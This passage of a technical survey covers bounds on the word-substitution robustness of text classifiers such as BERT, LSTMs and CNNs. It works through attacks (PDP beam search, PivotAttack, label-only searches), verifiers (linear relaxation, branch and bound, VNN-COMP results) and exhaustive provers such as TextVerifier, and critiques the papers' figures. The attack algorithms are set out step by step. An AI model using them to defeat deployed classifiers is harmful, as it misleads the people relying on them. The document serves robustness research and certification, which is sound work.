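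The two versions also use different rewards. Wu and colleagues directly reward the search for keeping the changed image close to the original, because they consider an arbitrary adversarial example only a loose upper bound. La Malfa and colleagues reward a fall in confidence and choose the closest successful substitute afterwards, so their search does not favour small embedding distances in the same way.

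### Pseudo-dynamic programming

Yang and colleagues designed their attack, pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP), to find flips with few changes. It starts from an exact method that goes through the word positions one by one. For each text built so far, the method creates one copy for each allowed word at the new position, including the original word. The final set contains every combination, so it must include the smallest flip. The exact method is impractical because, with five substitutes per word, the set grows sixfold at each position.

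PDP keeps the set small by discarding most of it at every step:

1. Keep only the K texts with the lowest score for the correct label.
2. Look ahead. Take a sample of these texts, try the substitutes at each position not yet used, and choose the position where the score can fall furthest.
3. Extend all K texts with every allowed word at that position.
4. If any of the new texts flips the label within the cap, return the best one. Otherwise repeat.

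After t steps, a text has at most t changes, so the search looks ahead to find a flip early and keep the number of changes low. It keeps K texts because a substitute that looks second-best now may work better in combination with a later one, but a greedy search would already have rejected it.

The name comes from dynamic programming, which also builds solutions from smaller ones. Discarding texts removes the guarantee of finding the fewest changes that flip the label, but it limits the number of classifier runs to growing at most with the square of the text length. A graphics processor can evaluate all the texts in a step together. Keeping the best K candidates is also called beam search. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) lists an earlier word-level attack of this type, TABS, from 2022.

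PDP also fails on the six-word text, whatever the value of K. It looks only one position ahead, so D and E still appear to have no effect. It selects A, B and C in its first three steps and returns the flip with three changes. With a cap of two changes, it would have to continue searching, but the text with only D replaced has the same margin as the original, so it ranks at the bottom and would be kept only if K were large enough to keep nearly every candidate.

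### Three attacks on the same word lists

Yang and colleagues compared PDP with TextFooler and SemPSO, a particle swarm attack. All three used the same substitution sets, with up to five synonyms per word, and could change at most 25% of the words. They attacked every correctly classified sentence in the MR test set and 1,000 correctly classified texts each from IMDB and SNLI. Each cell gives the percentage of texts whose label flipped, followed by the average percentage of words replaced in the successful attacks.

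| Data and model | TextFooler | SemPSO | PDP | Texts where PDP needed the fewest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, bidirectional LSTM | 55.0 / 12.09 | 72.3 / 10.64 | 74.4 / 10.44 | 33 of 880 |
| MR, BERT | 33.8 / 13.96 | 60.7 / 12.10 | 65.0 / 11.80 | 30 of 956 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 85.4 / 6.78 | 94.7 / 4.58 | 98.9 / 3.11 | 599 of 1,000 |
| IMDB, BERT | 71.4 / 8.47 | 87.1 / 4.31 | 89.9 / 2.87 | 498 of 1,000 |
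| SNLI, bidirectional LSTM | 59.2 / 15.76 | 50.5 / 15.99 | 76.4 / 14.91 | 31 of 1,000 |
| SNLI, BERT | 63.6 / 15.83 | 58.7 / 16.10 | 84.5 / 15.09 | 30 of 1,000 |

PDP flipped the most texts in every row and never needed to change more words than either of the other attacks on any text. For BERT on IMDB, it flipped 899 reviews and changed 2.87% of their words, while TextFooler flipped 714 and changed 8.47%. On long reviews, PDP often flips the label with fewer changes than the other attacks. On short sentences, the number of changes is usually the same, and PDP mainly helps by flipping texts that the others fail to flip.

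The averages are hard to compare because each covers only the texts that the attack flipped. Suppose attack X flips one text with two changes and fails on a second, while attack Y flips both, with two and ten changes. X has an average of two and Y an average of six, yet Y gives the same bound on the first text and a better one on the second. An attack can lower its average by failing on difficult texts. In Yang and colleagues' results, this probably puts PDP at a disadvantage because it flipped the most texts, yet it still has the lowest averages.

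Leaving out failures also makes the model look more fragile than the evidence shows. PDP's successful attacks on BERT changed an average of 4.52 words per IMDB review, but that average excludes the 101 reviews PDP did not flip. A better summary is the share of all texts that an attack flips with at most one change, at most two, and so on, counting every failure as unflipped. Yang and colleagues plot this share against the number of changes, and PDP gives the tightest upper bounds by this measure too.

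The average percentage of words changed can also suggest a different number of changes than the average count does. IMDB reviews average 215 words, and 2.87% of 215 is about 6.2 words, not 4.52. The two figures are compatible because one change in a short review is a large percentage, which pulls up the average percentage. Only the counts of changed words can serve directly as bounds on R.

### Attacks that see only the label

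Some attackers see only the final label, not the scores, so they can't tell whether a replacement has brought the text closer to a flip. Many of their attacks start with a heavily changed text that already has a different label, then work back towards the original. This suits upper bounds because every text along the way that keeps the wrong label proves an upper bound on the number of changes needed, and the attacker can keep the text with the fewest changes.

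*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach for using too many queries, and starts from the original text instead. It also criticises attacks that score words independently. The method looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the prediction from changing. For a set S, let p_S be the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S remain and the others change at random. The attack starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest p_S, until p_S passes a threshold τ. To reduce the number of queries, a bandit algorithm chooses where the next sample will be most informative. In one MR sentence, the pivot set was "great" and "character". The attack then replaces the pivot words, followed by other highly ranked words if queries remain.

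Replacing random combinations of words can reveal a joint effect that single replacements miss. If each word of the six-word text changes with probability one half, the label stays the same 65.6% of the time. Keeping either D or E unchanged raises this to 87.5%, while keeping A, B or C unchanged raises it only to 75%. Ranking the words by this increase puts D and E first, although a greedy ranking puts them last.

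Whether the attack then finds the smallest flip depends on τ. With τ = 0.85, D alone is a sufficient pivot set. Replacing D does not flip the label, but E ranks next, and replacing both does. With τ = 0.95, the attack adds A, B or C to the set, because keeping D and any one of these three prevents every flip. If it adds A, replacing D and A does not flip the label. If the attack then continues with the words that ranked highest in the last round, it also replaces B and C, for a total of four changes. The pivot set contains words that prevent flips when they are kept, but replacing those words together need not cause a flip. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that adding one word at a time is still greedy, and suggest beam search as an improvement that takes more computation.

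Papers on attacks from 2024 to 2026 often present a low number of changes as a sign of quality. *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), for example, claims higher success rates and fewer replaced words. These counts mean little without the success rate and the number of queries. PivotAttack first masks random words in each text and stops if the label seems unlikely to flip. This saves queries but leaves those texts without an upper bound.

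## Both bounds in embedding space: why the gap stays wide

When a verifier and an attack use the same distance measure, the maximal safe radius lies between their results. Shi and colleagues compared the two bounds for small transformers. La Malfa and colleagues later computed both for CNNs and LSTMs, and their average upper bounds were between 18 and more than 700 times as large as their average lower bounds. Much of this gap comes from how they defined and averaged the two bounds, and the rest comes from the limits of the verifier and the attack.

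They trained more than 20 networks, either three-layer CNNs or LSTMs with 256 units per gate, and deliberately did not tune them for the task. The data came from IMDB, SST, AG News and NEWS, a collection of short news texts in seven classes. They cut texts off at 100 words for IMDB and 14 for NEWS. They used three embeddings. GloVe and GloVeTwitter are built from counts of which words appear together. The third, from the Keras software library, has vectors that are trained along with the classifier and mostly capture whether a word is positive or negative.

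The main results concern changes to one word at a time. For the lower bound, a linear relaxation tool (CNN-Cert for CNNs, POPQORN for LSTMs) holds the rest of the text fixed and finds the largest ball around the word's embedding in which it can prove the label constant. The upper bound is the distance from the original word to the nearest substitute that flips the label, found by Monte Carlo tree search. Both are straight-line distances, given as fractions of the embedding space's diameter. The table shows some of the averages over 100 texts from each dataset, all for 50-dimensional embeddings.

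| Data and embedding | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio | Words with a flip found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 0.986 | 18 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 0.951 | 53 | 5.1 |
| AG News, Keras | 0.002 | 0.852 | 426 | 15.6 |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 180 | 10.8 |
| SST, Keras | 0.004 | 0.813 | 203 | 19.9 |
| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 92 | 37.4 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 0.679 | 679 | 34.0 |

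The largest ratios are imprecise because the lower bounds are given to only three decimal places. In the last row, rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 450 to 1,360.

### Four causes of the gap

The largest contribution comes from the placeholders for words without a known flip, which equal the full diameter, or 1 after normalisation. If the search finds flips for a share s of the words, at an average distance d̄, the average upper bound is

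(1 − s)·1 + s·d̄.

For SST with GloVe, s is 0.374, so placeholders account for 0.626 of the 0.646. The remaining 0.020 comes from the words that do have a flip, so their average distance is 0.020/0.374, or about 0.05. The paper describes the table's last column loosely, but reading it as the share of words with a flip fits all 13 combinations of data and embedding in the paper. In 12 of them, d̄ is between 0.04 and 0.06. In the other, IMDB with Keras, the search found too few flips to recover d̄ from the rounded figures.

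For the SST words with a known flip, the upper bound is therefore about eight times the average lower bound, not 92 times. This comparison is still rough, because the lower bound of 0.007 is an average over all words, and the words that flip easily probably have smaller radii than the rest.

Placeholders also make the average depend on which texts are in the sample. In one AG News item, which the network classified with 53% confidence, the search found a flip for 47 of the 48 words. In another, classified with 86% confidence, it found no flip for any of the 42 words, so each word adds a placeholder value of 1 to the average instead of a measured distance.

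Another part of the gap exists because the two bounds cover different sets. The lower bound must hold at every point of the ball, while the upper bound uses only points that are words. In the earlier toy embedding, the original word is at (0, 0) and its substitutes are at (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9). Suppose the label flips wherever the two coordinates add up to more than 1.1. Both substitutes flip the label, and the nearer one is 0.95 away. But the nearest point on the decision boundary, (0.55, 0.55), is only 0.78 away, and no word lies there. A perfect verifier would return 0.78 and a perfect attack on real words would return 0.95, so this part of the gap would remain.

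The difference can be larger still. If the label flips only when the sum is above 1.3, the perfect verifier returns 0.92, but neither substitute flips the label, so the upper bound under the placeholder rule would be the diameter of the unit square, 1.41. A 50-dimensional embedding space with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words is mostly empty, so the nearest point of the boundary is unlikely to be close to a word.

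Slack in the linear relaxation pushes the lower bound below the true radius. La Malfa and colleagues did not compute exact radii, so we cannot tell how much of the eightfold gap on SST comes from this slack.

The search excludes words that are far from the original or don't fit the grammar, so it can miss flips, which raises the upper bound. A flip caused by an excluded word would still give a valid upper bound on the ball's radius, because that word is also a point in the embedding space. For single-word changes, a simple solution is to try every word in the vocabulary, as Shi and colleagues did for transformers. Some words would still keep their placeholders, because replacing them with any other word in the vocabulary doesn't flip the label.

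The mismatch between balls and words disappears if both methods work on the same set. One option is to let the attack move the embedding freely instead of only swapping words, so that both bounds describe the ball. This gives exact answers about embeddings, but the embeddings it finds that flip the prediction may not correspond to any text. The other option is to restrict the verifier to words.

### What the bounds revealed about the networks

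If a word's lower bound is greater than 1, replacing that word alone cannot change the label, because every possible embedding lies within the proved radius. This guarantee covers all replacements, including antonyms and ungrammatical words. La Malfa and colleagues obtained such bounds for some IMDB reviews and CNNs with low-dimensional Keras embeddings, and for some texts the guarantee holds whichever word changes. For these words, the proved radius exceeds the placeholder of 1, so the placeholder is not a real upper bound.

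The provable radius shrinks quickly as embeddings get longer. For CNNs on SST with Keras embeddings, the average lower bound was:

| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.278 | 0.141 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional embeddings make models more robust, but dividing the radius by the diameter of the embedding space exaggerates how much the radius shrinks as dimensions increase. The diameter of a cube with sides of length 1 is the square root of the number of dimensions. If the embeddings fill the cube, the diameter grows by a factor of 4.5 between 5 and 100 dimensions, and the undivided radius still falls 31-fold, from about 0.62 to 0.02.

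The figures are also lower bounds, so they could fall because the relaxation becomes looser, even if the networks are equally robust. The paper reports that the tree search confirms the trend, but its single-word results on NEWS show a slight change in the opposite direction. The share of words with a flip fell from 34.0% to 29.1% when the GloVe embedding grew from 50 to 100 dimensions.

The same uncertainty affects the finding that LSTMs are less robust to changes in early words, which rests on POPQORN's lower bounds for NEWS and AG News. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this weakness to the LSTM's structure, in which a change to the first word passes through all the later steps and grows. But the bound for the first word is also computed through the most steps and loosens at each one. Comparing attacks on early and late words could distinguish the two explanations.

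Some results held for both kinds of network. The classification was harder to flip for texts with several strongly positive or negative words, and networks trained on long reviews were more robust than those trained on short excerpts, probably because the decision depends on more words. Counter-fitted vectors increased the lower bound by up to a factor of two for low-dimensional embeddings but helped less for higher-dimensional ones.

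Lower bounds can also help an attacker choose which words to replace. In one positive IMDB review, the word "many" had a very small certified radius, although LIME, a common method for explaining predictions, did not mark it as important. The tree search then found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative.

Small differences between embeddings, such as 0.004 for Keras and 0.007 for GloVe on SST, may be due to chance in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On handwritten digits, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of inputs that a verifier could certify at one perturbation size averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Text classifiers may vary less, but comparing two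 networks trained once each can't rule out chance. The fall from 0.278 to 0.002 is much harder to explain by chance, since it continues over five sizes.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the slack in a relaxation by dividing the problem into smaller ones. Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use some version of it:

1. *Attack.* Search the region for a flip, usually by following the gradient. If the search finds one, the region is unsafe and the work is done.
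2. *Bound.* Compute a lower bound on the margin by linear relaxation. If it is positive, the region is safe.
3. *Split.* If neither step settles the question, divide the region into two parts and repeat the process on each.

The region is safe once every part has a positive lower bound, and unsafe as soon as a point that changes the predicted label is found in any part. If time runs out before either happens, the result is undecided.

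A verifier can split the input region, for example by halving a box along one coordinate, or it can split on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Splitting on a ReLU creates one case where its input is at least zero and another where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate it.

The six-word text shows how this can rescue a failed proof. Suppose only A, B, C and D may change, and at most two of them at once. The lowest margin is then 0.5, so the text is safe. To save time, a verifier might reuse the limits −2 and 2 for z₂, which hold when every word may change. With the chord for these limits, it obtains

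margin ≥ 2.5 − a − b − c − 2d.

This falls to −0.5 when D and one of the other three words change, so the proof fails. The verifier now splits on z₂. Where z₂ ≤ 0, the ReLU outputs zero, and the margin is 2.5 − a − b − c, which is at least 0.5. Where z₂ ≥ 0, D must have changed, because z₂ = −2 + 2d. Then z₂ is zero and only one other word can change, so the margin is at least 1.5. Both parts are safe, so the whole region is safe.

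With k unsettled ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ parts, so the process always ends, but it can take exponential time. It is practical only if the bounds settle most parts after a few splits. Tighter bounds therefore save far more time than they take to compute, and much of the work in the leading tools goes into them. For example, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent and adds each split to the bound computation as a constraint. It also uses an exact optimisation solver for some small networks. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

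### Results on a text benchmark

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests tools on the same networks and regions, with equal time limits and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools still combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

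The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 cases with a time limit of 20 seconds each. The networks are tiny, with 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, or about 4,000 parameters. Their task is to recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into the input vector, and the proofs do not cover that step. In each case, the verifier must determine whether the network gives the correct label at every point of a box around the vectors for altered versions of a sentence.

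The table includes results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Open cases include timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown".

| Year and tool | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, α,β-CROWN | 418 (38.7%) | 662 (61.3%) | 0 |
| 2026, Vibecheck | 418 (38.7%) | 662 (61.3%) | 0 |
| 2026, PyRAT | 387 (35.8%) | 660 (61.1%) | 33 (3.1%) |
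| 2026, NNV | 254 (23.5%) | 645 (59.7%) | 181 (16.8%) |
| 2026, SuperSimple | 161 (14.9%) | 662 (61.3%) | 257 (23.8%) |
| 2025, α,β-CROWN | 433 (40.1%) | 647 (59.9%) | 0 |
| 2025, PyRAT | 331 (30.6%) | 647 (59.9%) | 102 (9.4%) |
| 2025, NNV | 172 (15.9%) | 176 (16.3%) | 732 (67.8%) |

The best tool settled every case in both years, so the two bounds are equal on these networks. The totals differ slightly between the years, presumably because the organisers drew different random boxes. About 60% of the boxes contain a point that the network misclassifies, although the networks were trained against attacks inside such boxes. That point need not be the embedding of a real sentence, as is true for any continuous region.

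The results for SuperSimple separate slack in the bounds from flips the attack missed. Its developer built it as a baseline that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. The attack refuted 662 cases, as many as the best complete tools, so it missed no flips and the remaining 418 boxes are all safe. The linear bounds proved only 161 of these and left 257 open, so the whole gap comes from slack in the relaxation.

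Attacks are not always this reliable. SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the competition, uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the benchmark's 60 cases, and SuperSimple's attack found none. The word searches in the previous section are also harder than an attack on safeNLP, because they cannot follow a gradient smoothly from one word to the next.

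The 2025 results also show that treating a failed search as a proof can produce many false proofs. SobolBox samples points, optimises from the most promising ones and reports a region as safe if every output it has computed stays within the limits. Kaulen and colleagues credit it with proving 795 safeNLP cases safe. But α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 cases, so at most 433 can be safe, and at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs must be false. The scoring penalised only 21 of SobolBox's answers.

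Rounding errors make it hard to tell safe from unsafe very close to the boundary. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could flip the label on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the region. If it misses the required output by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

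### From 128 units to larger networks

La Malfa and colleagues' classifiers are much larger than those in safeNLP. Their CNN slides 150 filters of size 3 × 3 over a grid of words and embedding coordinates. For a text of 25 words with 50 dimensions each, a stride of 1 and no padding give each filter 23 × 48 = 1,104 positions, so the first layer alone has 165,600 units. Changing a word in the middle of the text affects up to 21,600 of them.

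A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify, because only unsettled units need splitting. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an image network with 138 million parameters. But with 1,000 seconds per case, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases open on much smaller image classifiers that had been trained to make proofs easier. For one of these classifiers, 14% of cases remained open.

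Transformers are harder because the verifier also has to split on products and exponentials, and each part is still nonlinear after the split. The competition includes a benchmark with two small image transformers, which have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's 200 cases exclude those that a simple linear bound proves easily and those where a strong attack finds a flip. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues include a warning that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since it contains almost no cases with a known flip.

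## Both bounds in counted words: enumerating until they meet

A 12-layer BERT is far too large for the complete verifiers of the last section. But when the allowed changes are word substitutions from a list, running the classifier on every allowed text still gives exact answers. The two bounds meet at R = r once every text with up to r changes keeps the label and some text with r + 1 changes flips it.

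### Why a fixed number of changes keeps the problem polynomial

Yang and colleagues proved that for any fixed r, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a text with up to r changes flips the label. The proof counts the texts. Suppose m of the n words are replaceable and the longest substitution set has v words, including the original. To produce every text with at most r changes, choose r of the m positions and fill each with any word from its set. Filling a position with its original word leaves it unchanged, so this also covers texts with fewer than r changes. The number of texts is therefore at most

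C(m, r)·vʳ ≤ (nv)ʳ,

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of m. For fixed r this is a polynomial in n and v, and each text takes one run of the classifier.

The argument works only because the substitutes form a finite list, whereas a ball around even one embedding contains infinitely many points. The argument also requires r to stay fixed, because r is the exponent in the number of texts. If every word may change, r equals m, and the number of texts grows exponentially with the length of the text.

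Enumeration also leaves evidence that other people can check. A bug can make a verifier report that no flip exists when one does. Yang and colleagues point out that the list of all tested texts is itself a proof, and that anyone with access to the classifier can rerun the tests.

### What each additional change costs

If each of the m words has s substitutes, the exact number of texts with up to r changes is

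Σ C(m, k)·sᵏ, for k from 0 to r.

The table assumes five substitutes per word and a speed of 1,000 texts a second.

| Changes allowed | Texts, 20 words | Time | Texts, 100 words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds | 501 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 4,851 | 5 seconds | 124,251 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 147,351 | 2.5 minutes | 20.3 million | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 53 minutes | 2.47 billion | 29 days |
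| 5 | 51.6 million | 14 hours | 238 billion | 7.5 years |

Going from r to r + 1 changes multiplies the work by roughly s(m − r)/(r + 1). For 100 words with five substitutes each, going from three changes to four multiplies it by about 121, so a computer 100 times as fast could not quite handle one more change in the same time. Increasing the substitutes per word from five to 50 multiplies the number of texts with exactly r changes by 10ʳ.

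The assumed speed is realistic for BERT on short texts. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, tried every word of a 30,000-word vocabulary at every position of a sentence. For AG News, where sentences average 43 words, that makes about 1.3 million texts per sentence, which BERT classified in 720 seconds, or about 1,800 a second. For MR, where the average is 32 words, it makes about 960,000 texts, which took 415 seconds, or about 2,300 a second.

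### An exhaustive prover for BERT

Yang and colleagues turned the theorem into a program they call a simple prover, which runs the classifier on the texts with up to r changes and stops at the first one that flips the prediction. With the model's gradients, it can test the most sensitive positions first. This finds flips sooner but does not shorten a proof, which must cover every one of these texts.

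A successful attack limits how many changes the prover has to check. If PDP, a beam search, flips the label with d changes, the prover can determine R by checking all texts with up to d − 1 changes, starting with the fewest.

Yang and colleagues tested the prover on randomly chosen texts from three datasets, with up to five substitutes per word. Each cell gives the percentage of texts certified, followed by the average time per proof in seconds.

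| Data and model | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, bidirectional LSTM | 64.00 / 0.02 | 42.00 / 0.05 | 28.00 / 0.27 | 22.00 / 2.26 |
| MR, BERT | 80.00 / 0.24 | 60.00 / 2.49 | 43.50 / 20.95 | 32.50 / 46.23 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.41 / 0.13 | 68.01 / 2.89 | 54.50 / 953 | – |
| IMDB, BERT | 87.34 / 3.11 | 74.09 / 247 | 61.52 / 6,448 | – |
| SNLI, bidirectional LSTM | 43.10 / 0.01 | 23.13 / 0.07 | 17.48 / 0.11 | 15.37 / 0.23 |
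| SNLI, BERT | 28.57 / 0.01 | 11.99 / 0.06 | 7.63 / 0.07 | 6.42 / 0.04 |

The paper reports a sample size of 200 texts. This fits the results for MR, where every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, but not the results for IMDB or SNLI, so those samples must have been a different size.

Since the prover leaves no case undecided, the table gives exact values of R. For BERT on MR, R is 0 for 20% of the sentences, 1 for another 20%, 2 for 16.5%, 3 for 11%, and at least 4 for the remaining 32.5%. No relaxation-based method is nearly this precise for a model with 110 million parameters. BERT is more robust than the LSTM on both film-review datasets but less robust on SNLI.

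The certified SNLI sentences are probably unusual. At r = 4, the average proof for BERT took 0.04 seconds, while finding a flip took 3.17 seconds. On the same sentence, a proof should take longer because it has to run the model on every variant. At 1,000 texts a second, 0.04 seconds is enough for about 40 texts, but an eight-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 51,491 variants with up to four changes. Most of the 6.42% must therefore be sentences in which hardly any word has a substitute, so their certificates are due more to short substitute lists than to BERT. MR shows the same pattern, with 46 seconds for a proof at r = 4 and 257 for finding a flip.

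On IMDB, by contrast, BERT's flips at r = 3 took an average of 8 seconds to find, while its proofs took 1.8 hours. Yang and colleagues left out r = 4 because it took too long. Even 1.8 hours is short for reviews that average 215 words. With five substitutes for every word, a 215-word review would have about 205 million variants with up to three changes, and checking them all at 1,000 a second would take 57 hours. HowNet presumably lists few or no usable synonyms for many of the words, which would explain the shorter time.

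### How far the other bounds miss the exact answer

Once the exact answer is known, comparing each bound with it shows which one causes a gap. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) made this comparison for single-character edits in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, where Levenshtein distance is the edit distance defined earlier, counted in characters. Enumeration handles insertions and deletions without modification, whereas interval bounds normally need texts of a fixed length.

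The classifiers were character-level CNNs with one convolutional layer. For each of four datasets, the paper tests three versions of the network, and the table shows the one with the highest clean accuracy. All figures are percentages at one edit. Fake-News is a set of long news articles.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Exact | Proved with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 |
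| SST | 69.95 | 48.81 | 48.78 | 16.06 |
| Fake-News | 100.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 85.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 67.43 | 61.50 |

Across the twelve versions, accuracy under attack was never more than 0.17 points above the exact figure, while the interval bound was 0.7 to 35.5 points below it, so nearly the whole gap comes from the lower bound. With one edit, an attack only has to find the right position and character, and there is no joint effect like that of D and E to miss. These results therefore don't show that attacks are equally reliable when several changes have to work together.

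The interval method also took slightly longer than enumeration in every case. To build its box, it runs every edited text through the first layer, so it does most of the same computation as enumeration but gives a weaker answer.

At two edits, enumeration ran out of time. An AG News item can have up to 85,686 variants at one edit, because any character can be inserted at any position. Two edits give roughly half the square of that number, or more than three billion. Restricting the edits greatly reduces the number of variants. When Huang and colleagues allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys, the sentence "you've seen them a million times" had 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors.

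### TextVerifier

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, put enumeration and attack into one program, which narrows the gap between the bounds as it runs. It needs only the classifier's outputs and works as follows:

1. Drop words that carry little meaning, and list synonyms for the others using counter-fitted embeddings. Set p = 1.
2. Run the classifier on every text with p changed words, many at a time on a graphics processor. If any of them flips the label, return p as the answer.
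3. Otherwise, record p as the lower bound. Rank the p-word substitutions by how much each lowers the confidence in the correct label, and add them to the text one after another until the label flips.
4. Test what happens when each changed word goes back to the original. Restore the least important ones first, as many as possible without losing the flip. The number of words still changed is the upper bound.
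5. Raise p by one and return to step 2.

A user can stop the program at any time and read both bounds. Sun and Ruan also report the midpoint, with half the gap as the margin of error. For a CNN classifying one Yelp review, the first round gave bounds of 1 and 9, or 5 ± 4. After the third round, both bounds were 3.

The lower bound can rise only at the end of a round, and the rounds quickly get longer. For a 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms per word, the first three rounds test 1,000, 475,000 and 142.5 million texts. At 1,000 texts a second, these rounds take one second, eight minutes and 40 hours. Filtering reduces these numbers, but a user who stops the program during the third round usually gets the lower bound from the second.

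The paper's formula for the number of position sets makes the rounds look even larger. For q replaceable words, it gives q!/(q − p)!, which counts every order of the same p words separately. The order of replacement doesn't affect the finished text, so a program that followed the formula literally would do p! times the necessary work, or six times at p = 3.

Sun and Ruan also state a theorem that the upper bound never rises as p grows, arguing that a larger p gives the search more combinations to choose from. But steps 3 and 4 are greedy, and a greedy search with more options can end up with a worse result. The theorem holds if the program keeps the smallest upper bound it has found so far, which takes negligible computation.

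### The six-word text, settled in at most 22 runs

Enumeration first runs the classifier on the six-word text and on the six versions with one word replaced. All seven have a positive margin, so R ≥ 1. It then replaces two words at a time, which takes at most fifteen more runs, one for each pair. Replacing D and E flips the label, so R ≤ 1 and therefore R = 1.

TextVerifier reaches the same point in two rounds. In the first, no single replacement flips the label, so the lower bound is 1. TextVerifier then replaces A, B and C, as the greedy attacks did, and cannot restore any of them without undoing the flip, so the upper bound is 3. In the second round, it tests pairs, finds that replacing D and E flips the label, and returns 2.

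### A reported radius that is one too large

The true radius in this example is 1, not 2. Sun and Ruan define the maximal safe radius as the largest distance without a flip, but their program returns d*, the smallest distance with a flip. Their results are therefore one too high. For the Yelp review, where both bounds ended at 3, some three-word change flips the label and no two-word change does, so R = 2.

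Before the bounds meet, they apply to two different quantities. The first-round result of 1 and 9 for this review means that R ≥ 1 and d* ≤ 9. For R alone, the bounds are 1 and 8.

This mismatch also wastes computation. Suppose the program has proved that no text with three changes flips the label, and its attack has found a flip with four. Then d* = 4 and R = 3, so the search could stop. But the program's lower bound is 3 and its upper bound is 4, so it starts the round for p = 4. For a text with 100 replaceable words and five substitutes each, that round covers 2.45 billion texts, 121 times as many as the previous round, and can only confirm that a flip with four changes exists, which the attack already showed.

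### What fast convergence means

Sun and Ruan ran the program with BERT on 1,000 sentences from a dataset they do not name. BERT classified almost 900 of them correctly, and for more than 850 of these the two bounds met by the end of the second round. They present this as evidence that the method usually converges after a few rounds.

But the bounds meet in round p only if some way of replacing p words flips the label, or if the text has no more words to replace. So nearly all of the 850 sentences flip after one or two changes and have a safe radius of 0 or 1. The program finished quickly because the model was fragile under these substitutions. It would run much longer on a robust model, since each round without a flip leads to one that needs more computation.

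The prover of Yang and colleagues gave very different results for BERT, with only 40% of the MR sentences flipping within two changes. The length of the substitution lists probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues allowed five substitutes per word, while Sun and Ruan allowed up to 50 on MR and up to 20 on the other datasets.

A certificate from TextVerifier holds only for the words that pass the filter and the synonyms on the capped lists. Replacing a word that the filter excluded could still flip the label without invalidating the certificate. Sun and Ruan also limited texts to 100 words for MR and 50 for IMDB, Yelp and AG News. The average IMDB review is more than four times as long as the 50-word limit, so the results are weak evidence about full reviews. Sun and Ruan acknowledge that long texts and long lists slow convergence. Their program can still process such texts,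 but it leaves a wider gap between the bounds.

### Are the upper bounds tighter?

Sun and Ruan compared only their upper bounds, against six baseline attacks, because no other verifier worked in the same setting. The table shows the average number of changed words for BERT after the first round (p = 1). TextFooler is included because it appears in most such comparisons.

| Data | TextVerifier | Best other attack | TextFooler |
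|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.57 | 2.23 (BERT-Attack) | 3.15 |
| IMDB | 4.50 | 4.87 (particle swarm) | 15.55 |
| Yelp | 4.12 | 6.10 (BERT-Attack) | 9.59 |
| AG News | 3.67 | 5.96 (genetic) | 8.82 |

TextVerifier also had the lowest average for the CNN and the LSTM on every dataset, though for the LSTM on Yelp it was only slightly lower than PWWS (3.58 against 3.60). These averages are flipping distances, so 1.57 on MR corresponds to an average upper bound on R of 0.57.

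TextVerifier should have some advantage because its first round tests every single-word substitution, so it returns the smallest possible value whenever one of them flips the label. Step 4 then removes unnecessary changes from the other flips.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, because these averages also leave out failed attacks, and the table does not give success rates. The baselines may also draw their substitutes from other lists. One of them, TextBugger, changes characters within words, so it searches a different perturbation set.

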